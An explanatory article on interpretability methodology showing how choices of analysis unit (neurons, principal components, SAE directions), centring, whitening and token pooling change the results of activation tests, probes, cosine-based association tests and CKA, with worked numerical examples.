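# Neurons, rotated components or pooled tokens: how the choice of analysis unit changes what activation studies find

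## What an activation study measures and the choices it makes first

In an activation study, researchers feed a set of inputs to a neural network, record the numbers it computes on the way to its output (its activations), and test which of those numbers vary with some property of the inputs, such as whether a text is about sport or whether a statement is true. Such studies make up a good part of interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks work. Most of the recent ones deal with language models.

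A recording of a network's activations is a large block of numbers, and the researcher has to decide what to test in it. This means choosing whether to measure the numbers one at a time or in mixtures, whether to shift and rescale them first, and how to reduce the many words of a text to one data point. Researchers make these choices before running any statistical test, and often describe them in a line or two of a methods section. Two people who start from the same recording can report different associations because they chose differently.

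### The recording

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass one list of numbers per token through a stack of layers, each of which changes the list a little. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation vector, and each number in it is a coordinate. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) gives 768 coordinates per token for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

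A study might use 100 texts, 50 about sport and 50 about other things, each 60 tokens long. The researcher runs them through GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and represents each token at each layer as a vector of 1,024 coordinates. This produces an array of 100 × 60 × 24 × 1,024, or about 147 million numbers, each located by four indices (text, token, layer and coordinate). A token's position matters because, in a GPT-type model, its vector can carry information about the tokens before it but not the tokens after it. The vector for the sixtieth token may therefore reflect the whole text, while the vector for the first reflects only that token.

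Where in a layer the numbers come from also matters. A transformer layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Both add something to the token's vector and leave the rest in place. The running sum is the residual stream. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*,

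$$\mathbf{r}^{(i)} = \mathbf{r}^{(i-1)} + \mathbf{a}^{(i)} + \mathbf{m}^{(i)}$$

where $\mathbf{r}^{(i)}$ is the residual stream after layer $i$, $\mathbf{a}^{(i)}$ the attention output and $\mathbf{m}^{(i)}$ the MLP output. Inside the MLP there is a wider intermediate stage. For GPT-2 it looks like this, with $\mathbf{x}$ the vector that enters the block:

$$\mathbf{h} = \mathrm{GELU}(W_1\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_1), \qquad \mathbf{m} = W_2\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_2$$

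GELU is an elementwise nonlinearity, meaning that it acts on each number separately. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and squashes negative ones towards zero. The entries of $\mathbf{h}$ are the MLP activations, and the entries of $\mathbf{m}$ are the MLP outputs, the values after the output projection $W_2$. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), an MLP layer typically has four times as many entries in $\mathbf{h}$ as the stream has coordinates. GPT-2 Medium fits this pattern, with 4,096 entries and 1,024 coordinates. Each entry of $\mathbf{h}$ sets how much of one column of $W_2$ the block adds to the stream. A single MLP output coordinate is therefore a weighted sum of all 4,096 activations and does not correspond to any single one. Newer models such as Llama use a gated version, in which the block computes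 two vectors from $\mathbf{x}$, passes one through the nonlinearity and multiplies the two entry by entry before the output projection.

### Neurons and the privileged basis

The obvious thing to test is a single coordinate, such as coordinate 2,310 of the MLP activations at layer 18. If it tends to be high on the sport texts and low on the others, the researcher has found an association. Most people would call that coordinate a neuron, but the literature uses the word loosely. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of interpretability methods, applies it to every stored coordinate in the network. *CSP-Atlas* (2026) defines a neuron as one dimension of the MLP output. A narrower definition is more helpful here, in which a neuron is a coordinate taken just after an elementwise nonlinearity. MLP activations then consist of neurons (the gated products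 in newer models count too), and the residual stream has none.

The restriction is based on an argument about rotation. A rotation is a change of axes that keeps all lengths and distances, represented by a matrix $R$ with $R^\top R = I$. Suppose someone replaces every residual stream vector $\mathbf{r}$ by $R\mathbf{r}$, then multiplies $R^\top$ into each weight matrix that takes its input from the stream and $R$ into each matrix that adds its output to the stream. A layer that computed $W\mathbf{r}$ now computes $WR^\top R\mathbf{r}$, which equals $W\mathbf{r}$. Apart from a small complication in the normalisation step, the model's behaviour doesn't change, but every coordinate of the stream is now a mixture of all the old ones. So nothing in the model's behaviour can make coordinate 300 of the stream more meaningful than any other direction.

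Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call such a set of axes a non-privileged basis. In a privileged basis, something about the architecture makes the stored axes special. The MLP activations have a privileged basis by design, because the rotation trick fails at the nonlinearity. For example, ReLU, a simpler nonlinearity that turns negative numbers into zero, sends (1, −1) to (1, 0). If we first turn the axes by 45 degrees, the same vector has the coordinates (√2, 0). ReLU leaves those unchanged, and turning the axes back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The result depends on which axes the function acts along, and adjusting the neighbouring matrices cannot in general repair the difference.

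Theory predicts that anything the model represents in the residual stream will be spread across all the coordinates. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) puts the expected share per coordinate at about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the magnitude, where $d$ is the number of coordinates, or one thirty-second for 1,024 coordinates. Trained models depart from this prediction in a few coordinates, probably because of how the optimiser updates the weights.

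A privileged basis makes it reasonable to ask whether a neuron means something, but does not guarantee that it does. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars. A leading explanation is superposition. A space with $n$ coordinates has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore store far more features than it has neurons, with a little interference between them, and most of those features will not line up with any single neuron.

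### Components

If meaning does not sit on single coordinates, the analyst can look along other directions. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) print a sentence vector as an unreadable list of decimals. They point out that the geometry among many such vectors can stay orderly even after stretching, rotation and shifting have made the individual numbers opaque. A direction in this sense is a weighted sum of coordinates, and the analyst has to supply the weights because they are not part of the network.

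One way to get a direction is from the labels. Suppose that on two coordinates the sport texts average (3, 1) and the other texts average (1, 3), so the difference between the groups is spread across both coordinates. Subtracting the second mean from the first gives (2, −2), or (0.71, −0.71) when scaled to length 1. A text's value on this difference-of-means direction is 0.71 times its first coordinate minus 0.71 times its second. Because the direction was built using the labels, testing it on the same texts is partly circular, and careful researchers hold some texts back for the test.

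Principal components are computed without labels. PC1 is the direction along which the activation vectors vary most, PC2 is the direction at right angles to PC1 with the most remaining variation, and so on until there are as many components as coordinates. Together they form a rotation of the native basis, the axes as the network stores them. PC1 may not be the direction researchers are interested in. In the two-coordinate example, if both numbers rise and fall together strongly from text to text for a reason unrelated to topic, PC1 will be close to (0.71, 0.71). That is almost perpendicular to the sport direction, so the topic would show up mainly on PC2.

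A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a separate small model that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a few active directions out of a large learned set. For an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ it computes

$$\mathbf{f} = g\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{pre}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{enc}}\big)$$

where $g$ is a nonlinearity that leaves most entries of $\mathbf{f}$ at zero. It then adds up the directions that belong to the non-zero entries, each weighted by its entry, to approximate $\mathbf{x}$. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used the method to pull a large number of interpretable features out of a one-layer transformer. SAE directions are components only in a loose sense. Arora and colleagues, for instance, work with SAEs that have eight times as many directions as the vectors have coordinates, and so many directions can't all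 be at right angles. The rebuilding is also imperfect, so some of what the network computed ends up in an error term that no direction accounts for.

### Shifting, scaling and pooling

Once the axes are chosen, the sport study still needs an origin and a scale. Centring subtracts a mean vector $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ from every activation vector. Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, giving $(x_j - \mu_j)/\sigma_j$. Whitening computes $\Sigma^{-1/2}(\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu})$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and makes all directions uncorrelated and equally variable. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 50 and the rest have about 1, that coordinate dominates the distances between raw vectors, but after standardising it counts like any other.

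Many transformers contain a step called LayerNorm, which *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) describes as centring and normalising the residual stream before each feed-forward block. This is easy to confuse with the analyst's centring. LayerNorm subtracts the average over the coordinates of one token's vector, whereas the analyst subtracts each coordinate's average over many vectors. A recording that has been through LayerNorm may therefore still be far from centred in the analyst's sense.

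The sport study also has 60 vectors per text but only one label per text. Pooling combines the token vectors into one vector or one score for each text. The usual options are the mean over tokens, the maximum, the last token alone, or a weighted average with learned weights. These options can rank the same texts differently. Suppose a neuron takes the values 0, 9, 0 on the three tokens of one text and 3, 3, 3 on those of another. The mean is 3 for both texts, the maximum is higher for the first (9 against 3), and the last token is higher for the second (3 against 0). When maximum pooling is applied to whole vectors, it can also create a vector that the network never produced, such as (5, 5) from the tokens (5, 0) and (0, 5).

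Pooling produces a third kind of unit, alongside neurons and components, that represents a whole text. *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) treats mean pooling as compression and examines which learned directions it preserves. A direction associated with numerical tokens, for example, had little influence on the final sentence vector.

### Rows and columns

"Unit of analysis" runs two questions together. Arora and colleagues use the phrase for features, the things inside the network that they measure. A statistician would more often mean the cases being counted. It helps to think of a flat data table: each column is a variable (a neuron, a component) and each row an observation (a token, a text, a training run). Choosing axes settles the columns. Pooling mostly settles the rows. For one layer of GPT-2 Medium, the sport study could produce any of these tables from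 the same 100 texts:

| What goes into the test | Columns | Rows |
|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons, every token a row | 4,096 | 6,000 |
| MLP neurons, mean over each text | 4,096 | 100 |
| MLP neurons, each token position a separate column | 245,760 | 100 |
| First 50 principal components of the residual stream, last token | 50 | 100 |
| SAE directions (eight per stream coordinate), maximum over each text | 8,192 | 100 |

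The 60 tokens of a text share a label and much else, so they should not be counted as 60 separate confirmations, and the table with 6,000 rows is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Keeping positions separate does have precedent. Arora and colleagues treat the same neuron at two token positions as two distinct nodes when they trace how a model computes an answer.

Rows can also be whole networks. McCoy and colleagues train 10 copies of one small network that reverses lists of letters. A claim about what such training tends to produce rests on 10 observations, however many lists each copy processes. The columns must also be chosen carefully, since there is no particular reason to expect neuron 7 of one copy to correspond to neuron 7 of another.

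*Atomic Literary Styling* (Enkhbayar, 2025), a preprint, has a design close to that of the sport study. It compares Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* with an imitation by GPT-4. Enkhbayar cut both texts into overlapping chunks of 512 tokens, ran them through GPT-2 Medium, and averaged the MLP activations over each chunk. This gave 156 rows for Melville and 153 for the imitation, with 32,768 columns from eight layers. The design is clear, but the results are not safe to use. The preprint gives the largest effect size as 1.4 in one place and 3.12 in another, and a 14,000-word story cut with the stated overlap of 128 tokens should yield about 50 chunks rather than 156.

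### Tests of association

The simplest test goes through the table column by column. With a yes-or-no label it is usually a t-test, which divides the difference between the two group means by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}}$$

When the label is a numerical rating, the test is a correlation. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) instead compares two groups of sentences written by a language model, 40 that ought to activate a given neuron and 40 neutral ones. The test uses the neuron's peak value in each sentence, so each row is a sentence, the pooling is by maximum, and the one neuron is the only column. The sport study has 4,096 neurons in one layer, and at the customary 5% threshold about 205 of them would pass even if none had anything to do with sport. Studies therefore tighten the threshold, often by dividing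 it by the number of tests.

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that uses all the columns at once. It learns weights $\mathbf{w}$ and a constant $b$ so that $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x} + b$ predicts the label. It can find a property spread so thinly over hundreds of coordinates that no column-by-column test would pick it up. But with 4,096 columns and 100 rows, a linear classifier can almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random, so only accuracy on texts left out of the training is informative. Mueller and colleagues add that probing studies lack consistent baselines and that probes are correlational, so a successful probe is no evidence that the network uses the property.

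Embedding association tests work with angles. "Embedding" here means a vector that stands for a word or a text, and the cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so that it is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The analyst picks two sets of reference vectors, perhaps $A$ for words like "goal" and "referee" and $B$ for words like "budget" and "minister", and computes for each text vector $\mathbf{t}$

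$$s(\mathbf{t}, A, B) = \operatorname{mean}_{\mathbf{a}\in A}\cos(\mathbf{t},\mathbf{a}) - \operatorname{mean}_{\mathbf{b}\in B}\cos(\mathbf{t},\mathbf{b})$$

The test reports an association if the sport texts score higher than the others by more than random reshuffling of the labels would produce. The result doesn't list individual coordinates, but every cosine used to compute it depends on all of them and on the position of the origin.

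Similarity measures between whole representations depend even less on the coordinates. Bereska and Gavves mention them as a way to compare what different networks have learned, where the columns of the two tables do not match. A common version computes the similarity of every pair of texts in one representation (4,950 pairs for 100 texts), does the same in the other, and correlates the two lists. The second list need not come from a network. For the sport study, it could hold a 1 for each pair of texts on the same side of the sport divide and a 0 for each mixed pair.

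## Mathematical evidence: which tests change under rotation, scaling and pooling

Centring, standardising, rotating and averaging over tokens are simple operations on a table of numbers, so we can work out their effect on a test without running a network. We replace every activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ in the test's formula with its transformed version and check whether the transformation cancels. If it always cancels, the test is invariant to that transformation, and two analysts who differ only in whether they applied it will report the same result.

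Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, arrange the usual transformations in a hierarchy. A shift adds one fixed vector to every activation vector, as centring does. Uniform scaling multiplies every activation vector by the same positive number. An invertible linear map multiplies each activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ by a square matrix $A$ that has an inverse. It can be a rotation, but it can also stretch some directions more than others. An affine map adds a shift to an invertible linear map. Standardising and whitening are both affine maps, but standardising never mixes coordinates and whitening usually does.

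| Test | Shift | Uniform scaling | Rescaling each coordinate | Rotation | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t-test or correlation, one coordinate at a time | same | same | same | changes | changes |
| Linear probe without a penalty | same | same | same | same | same |
| Ridge probe | same | changes | changes | same | changes |
| Lasso probe | same | changes | changes | changes | changes |
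| t-test on principal components | same | same | changes | same | changes |
| Cosine similarity | changes | same | changes | same | changes |
| Centred linear CKA | same | same | changes | same | changes |

The table assumes that the penalty-free probe has a unique best fit, that the ridge and lasso probes have an unpenalised intercept, and that the principal components come from centred data. The "changes" entries for ridge and lasso under uniform scaling no longer apply if the analyst adjusts the penalty to match the scaling.

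### One coordinate at a time

Suppose an analyst replaces coordinate $x_j$ with $ax_j + c$, where $a$ is positive. The constant $c$ drops out of the difference between the group means, and $a$ multiplies both that difference and its standard error, so $t$ stays the same. A correlation stays the same for the same reason. Centring and standardising therefore can't change a column-by-column result, however lopsided the raw activations are.

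Rotation is different because each new coordinate is a mixture of old ones. It helps to use the effect size $d$, the difference between the class means divided by the standard deviation within a class. With 50 texts per class, $t = 5d$. Let $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ be the vector of mean differences and $\Sigma_w$ the covariance matrix within a class. Along an axis $\mathbf{r}$ of length 1, the effect size is

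$$d(\mathbf{r}) = \frac{\mathbf{r}^\top\boldsymbol{\delta}}{\sqrt{\mathbf{r}^\top\Sigma_w\,\mathbf{r}}}$$

A rotation can alter the top of this fraction, the bottom, or both.

Here is a case where most of the change comes from the bottom. Take two coordinates with variance 1 within each class, a within-class correlation of 0.98, and class means that differ by (0.2, −0.2). Ignoring sampling noise, the four obvious axes give:

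| Axis | Mean difference | Standard deviation within a class | Effect size | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Coordinate 2 | −0.20 | 1.00 | −0.2 | −1 |
| PC1, (0.71, 0.71) | 0.00 | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference axis, (0.71, −0.71) | 0.28 | 0.14 | 2 | 10 |

The two coordinates fluctuate together, so subtracting one from the other cancels the shared fluctuation while keeping the class difference. An analyst who tests only single coordinates finds nothing, and neither does one who tests only PC1, even though PC1 holds 98% of the total variance (1.98 out of 2.02). The common rule of keeping enough components to explain 95% of the variance would therefore keep only PC1 and discard the one informative direction. A cut-off halfway between the class means sorts 84% of texts correctly on the difference axis, against 54% on either coordinate.

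Rotation can also hide a difference that single-coordinate tests detect. Suppose two classes of texts differ by 1.6 on one of 1,024 coordinates and not at all on the others, with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 on every coordinate. Testing the coordinate that differs gives $t = 8$, which is significant even when the significance threshold is divided by 1,024. After a random rotation, the noise variance along each axis is still 1, but the difference along a typical axis is only about $1/\sqrt{1024} = 1/32$ as large. The effect size per axis drops to about 0.05 and $t$ to about 0.25, so the single-coordinate tests no longer detect the difference, even though the classes are exactly as separable as before.

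### Linear probes and their penalties

A linear probe can undo a change of axes by changing its weights. If $\mathbf{x}' = A\mathbf{x}$, then

$$\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x} + b = (A^{-\top}\mathbf{w})^\top\mathbf{x}' + b$$

so every score that was available before is still available, from different weights. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) writes out the general version with a shift. Without a penalty on the weights, the best fit depends only on the scores. The probe therefore makes the same predictions in the native basis, in the principal-component basis (with all components kept) and after whitening.

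The weights do change, and so do the angles between them. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) divides two models' activations by the same per-coordinate standard deviations before measuring the angle between their probe directions. If the models were scaled separately, part of the angle would come from the scaling.

Many activation studies don't meet the condition that the best fit be unique. With 100 texts and 1,024 coordinates, infinitely many weight vectors fit the labels perfectly, and the software has to pick one by some other rule. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that with so many parameters, or when training stops early, the solution depends on the scale of the input. The "same" entries in the table's second row therefore hold only for studies with more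 observations than coordinates.

Ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2$ to the fitting error. Rotating the activations by $R$ turns $\mathbf{w}$ into $R\mathbf{w}$, which has the same length, so the penalty is unchanged and the fitted probe makes the same predictions. Ng (2004) proves this for logistic regression in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*. A general invertible linear map $A$ turns the weights into $A^{-\top}\mathbf{w}$, whose length generally differs, so the penalty changes and the fitted probe can make different predictions.

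The two-coordinate example shows how much this can matter. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, derive the weight that ridge regression puts on each principal component:

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where cov is the component's covariance with the label, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $n$ the number of observations. Code the labels as ±½. The difference axis has covariance 0.07 and variance 0.04. PC1 has no true covariance with the label, but in a sample of 100 texts chance alone typically produces about 0.07 as well. Without a penalty the weights are 1.77 on the difference axis and 0.04 on PC1, and the probe's effect size on new texts is just under 2. With $\lambda = 100$ they become 0.068 and 0.024. PC1 is ten times noisier, so it now dominates the score, and the effect size falls to about 0.56. Whitening the data first would have prevented this,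 because the penalty then shrinks both weights by the same factor. Standardising wouldn't have helped, since the two coordinates already have equal variance.

The lasso penalises $\sum_j|w_j|$ instead, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. The weights (1, 0) have a penalty of 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the same probe's weights to (0.71, 0.71) and raises the penalty to 1.41. The lasso therefore penalises a signal less when it lies along only a few of the axes the analyst supplies.

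Rotation invariance can be a disadvantage when only one coordinate is relevant. Ng also proves that for any rotation-invariant learning method, there is a problem of this kind where the number of training examples needed grows at least linearly with the total number of coordinates. For the lasso, the number grows only logarithmically. In Ng's simulation with 100 examples and one relevant coordinate, the lasso's error stayed low with 1,000 coordinates, while the ridge version's error approached that of random guessing.

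The example with 1,024 coordinates fits this result. The difference-of-means direction rotates with the data, so its performance is the same in any basis. With 50 texts per class, its effect size on new texts is only about 0.39, because it picks up estimation noise from all 1,024 axes. Picking the coordinate with the largest $t$ keeps the full effect size of 1.6 if the analyst uses the native basis.

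### Principal components and cosines

Rotating the activations by $R$ changes their covariance matrix from $\Sigma$ to $R\Sigma R^\top$ and each principal direction from $\mathbf{v}$ to $R\mathbf{v}$. A text with activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ keeps the same value on each component, because $(R\mathbf{v})^\top R\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{x}$.

Rescaling coordinates separately does not simply rescale their principal components. For example, if two coordinates have standard deviations of 50 and 1 and a correlation of 0.1, PC1 is almost exactly the first coordinate. After standardising, PC1 is (0.71, 0.71), an equal mix of the two. Two studies that both report "PC1" may mean quite different directions if only one standardised. Standardising also ties the components to the native basis, because it gives the stored coordinates equal variance. Ng therefore counts methods that start with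 principal components as rotation-invariant only if the coordinates have not been rescaled first.

Whitening gives every direction equal variance, so there is no longer a first principal component, and directions that held only slight noise count as much as any other. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) illustrates this with an artificial representation that encodes three factors linearly and adds a little noise. A score for how well the factors predict the whitened activations is above 0.95 over the first 3 components but below 0.30 over 64. The representation is the same in both cases, but most of the 64 components contain only noise.

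Rotation leaves cosine similarity unchanged because it preserves dot products and lengths, both of which a shift changes. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 99/101, or about 0.98. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. Any two different vectors point in opposite directions after their own mean is subtracted, so a larger set is a slightly fairer example. With (10, 2) and (10, −2) added, the mean is still (10, 0) and all the raw cosines are above 0.92, but after centring every pair has a cosine of either +1 or −1.

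Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine into one contribution per coordinate:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

In the cosine similarity between (10, 1) and (10, −1), the first coordinate contributes 0.99 and the second −0.01. A coordinate whose average is far from zero adds roughly the same large amount to every cosine, whether or not it carries information about the inputs.

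Embedding association tests have the same problem, and centring can even reverse the sign of their result. Suppose the mean over a corpus is (10, 0), the text vector is (10, 2), the reference vector for sport is (10, 6) and the one for politics is (10, −1). The raw cosines are 0.942 with sport and 0.956 with politics, so the test associates the text with politics. Subtracting the mean changes the text vector to (0, 2) and the reference vectors to (0, 6) and (0, −1). The cosines are then +1 with sport and −1 with politics, so the test associates the text with sport.

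### Centred linear CKA

To compare whole representations, researchers often use centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues introduced to the study of neural networks. Let $X$ and $Y$ be two tables with the same inputs as rows and any number of columns each, and subtract each column's mean. Linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

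where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The top adds up the squared covariances between every column of one table and every column of the other (up to a constant), and the bottom rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1. An equivalent reading is that CKA computes the dot product of every pair of inputs in each representation and measures how far the two lists agree.

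CKA doesn't change when $X$ is shifted, rotated or scaled uniformly. Column centring removes any shift. Rotating $X$ to $XR$ leaves $\lVert Y^\top XR\rVert_F$ and $\lVert R^\top X^\top XR\rVert_F$ unchanged because a rotation preserves the sum of squares. Multiplying $X$ by $a$ multiplies both the numerator and denominator by $a^2$, so the factors cancel. They generally don't cancel when columns are scaled by different amounts. For example, if $X$ has two uncorrelated columns of equal variance and $Y$ is a copy of $X$, CKA is 1. Multiplying only the first column of $X$ by 10 lowers CKA to 0.71.

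Large-variance directions also dominate CKA. In the two-coordinate example, the CKA between the activations and the class label is 0.01, although the difference axis separates the classes with an effect size of 2. Whitening the activations raises the CKA to 0.35.

Raw CKA values can also be too high. For two unrelated tables of random numbers with 100 rows and 1,024 columns each, the formula gives about 0.91 because there are so many more columns than rows. Without a correction, a CKA of 0.9 from a small sample is therefore weak evidence of similarity. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) deals with a correction for this kind of bias.

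An alternative, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), finds weighted sums of the columns in each table that correlate as strongly as possible. Like the penalty-free probe, it is invariant to every invertible linear map. Kornblith and colleagues prove that this invariance makes a measure uninformative when there are at least as many coordinates as inputs, because some invertible map can then turn any table of $n$ rows and rank $n$ into any other. A fully invariant measure must therefore give all these tables the same score. With 100 texts and 1,024 coordinates, a trained network would score the same as most tables of random numbers.

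Popular variants of CCA lose some of its invariance. SVCCA first discards low-variance principal components, and which ones it discards depends on the scaling. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) compared representations with unevenly rescaled copies of themselves. CCA gave exactly 1, and SVCCA gave 0.97 to 0.99. The same paper classes another variant, PWCCA, as fully invariant, while Kornblith and colleagues and Klabunde and colleagues both list it as not invariant. The disagreement seems to depend on which representations are compared. PWCCA is a weighted average of the canonical correlations. Between a representation and its own rescaled copy, these all equal 1, so the weights don't matter. Between two different representations, the correlations vary and the weights depend on the raw coordinates, so rescaling can change the score.

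Sources also disagree about representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates two lists of pairwise distances. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, count it as rotation-invariant, whereas Klabunde and colleagues say, more accurately, that this depends on the distance used. Rotation preserves Euclidean and cosine distances but not distances based on the Pearson correlation between two activation vectors. Pearson correlation subtracts each vector's average over its coordinates, and that average depends on the choice of axes.

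Khosla and Williams point out that many different sets of single-neuron responses can produce the same overall geometry, so a measure that compares only geometry can't distinguish them. They propose a distance that matches neurons one by one and therefore changes under rotation. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, tested this limitation directly. They trained small image networks to recognise handwritten digits, some of them with an extra training term that pushed each neuron to specialise in one digit. CKA was 0.976 both between ordinary networks and between ordinary and specialised ones, while a measure of how the neurons group together fell from 0.958 in the first comparison to 0.502 in the second. The drop is expected, since the extra term was designed to regroup the neurons, but it's good evidence that CKA can miss a large change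 at the level of single neurons. The specialised networks were also somewhat worse at recognising heavily blurred digits (28% against 32%).

### Pooling

Pooling changes the rows of the table, and an invariance argument only starts once the rows exist. The mean has one convenient property. For a text with $T$ tokens,

$$\mathbf{w}^\top\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\mathbf{x}_t\Big) + b = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t\big(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x}_t + b\big)$$

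so a linear score of the mean vector equals the mean of the token scores. An analyst with a fixed linear probe can average first or score first and get the same number. (Training a probe on mean vectors and training one on single tokens are still different problems and will usually give different weights.) The mean also commutes with rotation, since the average of the rotated vectors is the rotated average.

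With maximum pooling, the result can change depending on whether pooling comes before or after a linear score or a rotation. With the weights (1, −1), the tokens (5, 0) and (0, 5) score 5 and −5, so the maximum score is 5, but their pooled vector (5, 5) scores 0. Rotation also changes the result. The tokens (1, 0) and (0, 1) pool to (1, 1), which has length 1.41. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the same tokens become (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71), and they pool to (0.71, 0.71), which has length 1. Maximum pooling therefore makes every later step depend on the axes, including tests like CKA that are otherwise rotation-invariant.

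With a nonlinear probe, averaging tokens before applying the probe can give a different result from averaging the probe's outputs. A logistic probe, for example, turns a score into a probability with an S-shaped curve. If two tokens score 10 and −2, their mean score of 4 corresponds to a probability of 0.98, but their separate probabilities, nearly 1 and 0.12, average 0.56. Squaring the scores also produces a mismatch. Token scores of 1 and −1 have a mean of 0, whose square is 0, but the mean of their squares is 1.

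The choice between mean and maximum pooling can reverse the sign of an association. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on one token of text A and 0 on the other 99, and 1 on all 100 tokens of text B. The means are 0.1 for A and 1 for B, while the maxima are 10 for A and 1 for B. If the sport texts look like A and the others like B, the neuron is negatively associated with sport under mean pooling and positively under maximum pooling. Both results are correct, because the mean measures how active the neuron is throughout a text and the maximum shows whether it ever responds strongly.

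A different reversal happens when the analyst treats all tokens as one sample instead of pooling them by text. Suppose each token has an activation and a rating of some property, written as a pair. One text has the tokens (1, 5), (2, 6), (3, 7), and another has (5, 1), (6, 2), (7, 3). The correlation is +1 within each text but −0.71 over all six tokens. Mean pooling reduces the texts to (2, 6) and (6, 2), and the correlation across texts is −1, as it is for any two points on a downward slope.

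This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds inside every group reverses when the groups are merged. The sum of products behind the correlation splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{-20}_{\text{all tokens}} = \underbrace{4}_{\text{within texts}} + \underbrace{(-24)}_{\text{between texts}}$$

Mean pooling keeps only the variation in activations between texts, while subtracting each text's mean from its tokens keeps only the variation within texts. Leaving the tokens as they are mixes the two, in proportions that depend on how much the texts differ from one another. A study of whether a neuron's activation changes with sentiment from word to word needs the within-text variation, while a study of whether positive reviews activate the neuron more needs the between-text variation.

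Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, measured how much the grouping of inputs affects model comparisons. They compared speech models by how well each one reproduces the acoustic layout of vowels, which can be measured from the recordings without using the models. Across 27 representations and 15 languages, the gap between trained models and simple spectral features was 0.0545. Changing which vowel categories were compared, while keeping their number fixed, moved that gap by 0.146 on average. Changing only the number of categories, from 5 to 28, moved it by 0.005. These figures can't be carried over from speech to text, but in both cases RSA and CKA take the grouping of inputs as given, so their invariances don't protect a result against a different grouping.

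### What algebra cannot settle

The formula for $d(\mathbf{r})$ depends on the class difference $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ and the covariance $\Sigma_w$, which both have to be measured in a real network. When the difference lies on one stored coordinate, as in the example with 1,024 coordinates, testing neurons is the sensible choice and rotating first is harmful, but testing neurons can completely miss a difference that lies across correlated coordinates. The algebra does not make either case more likely. Reanalyses of language models have found that a few directions can account for most of the variance, but a dominant PC1 does not necessarily carry the property under study.

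It is also unclear how much invariance to require. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) argues for invariance to affine maps. It proves that, under mild conditions, if two models always produce identical output scores, their final-layer representations differ only by an affine map. A finding that such a map could destroy would then depend on arbitrary details of how a model stores information. The paper also shows that, among probes with a limited number of adjustable parameters, linear and higher-degree polynomial probes meet this requirement, but probes restricted to a few chosen coordinates don't.

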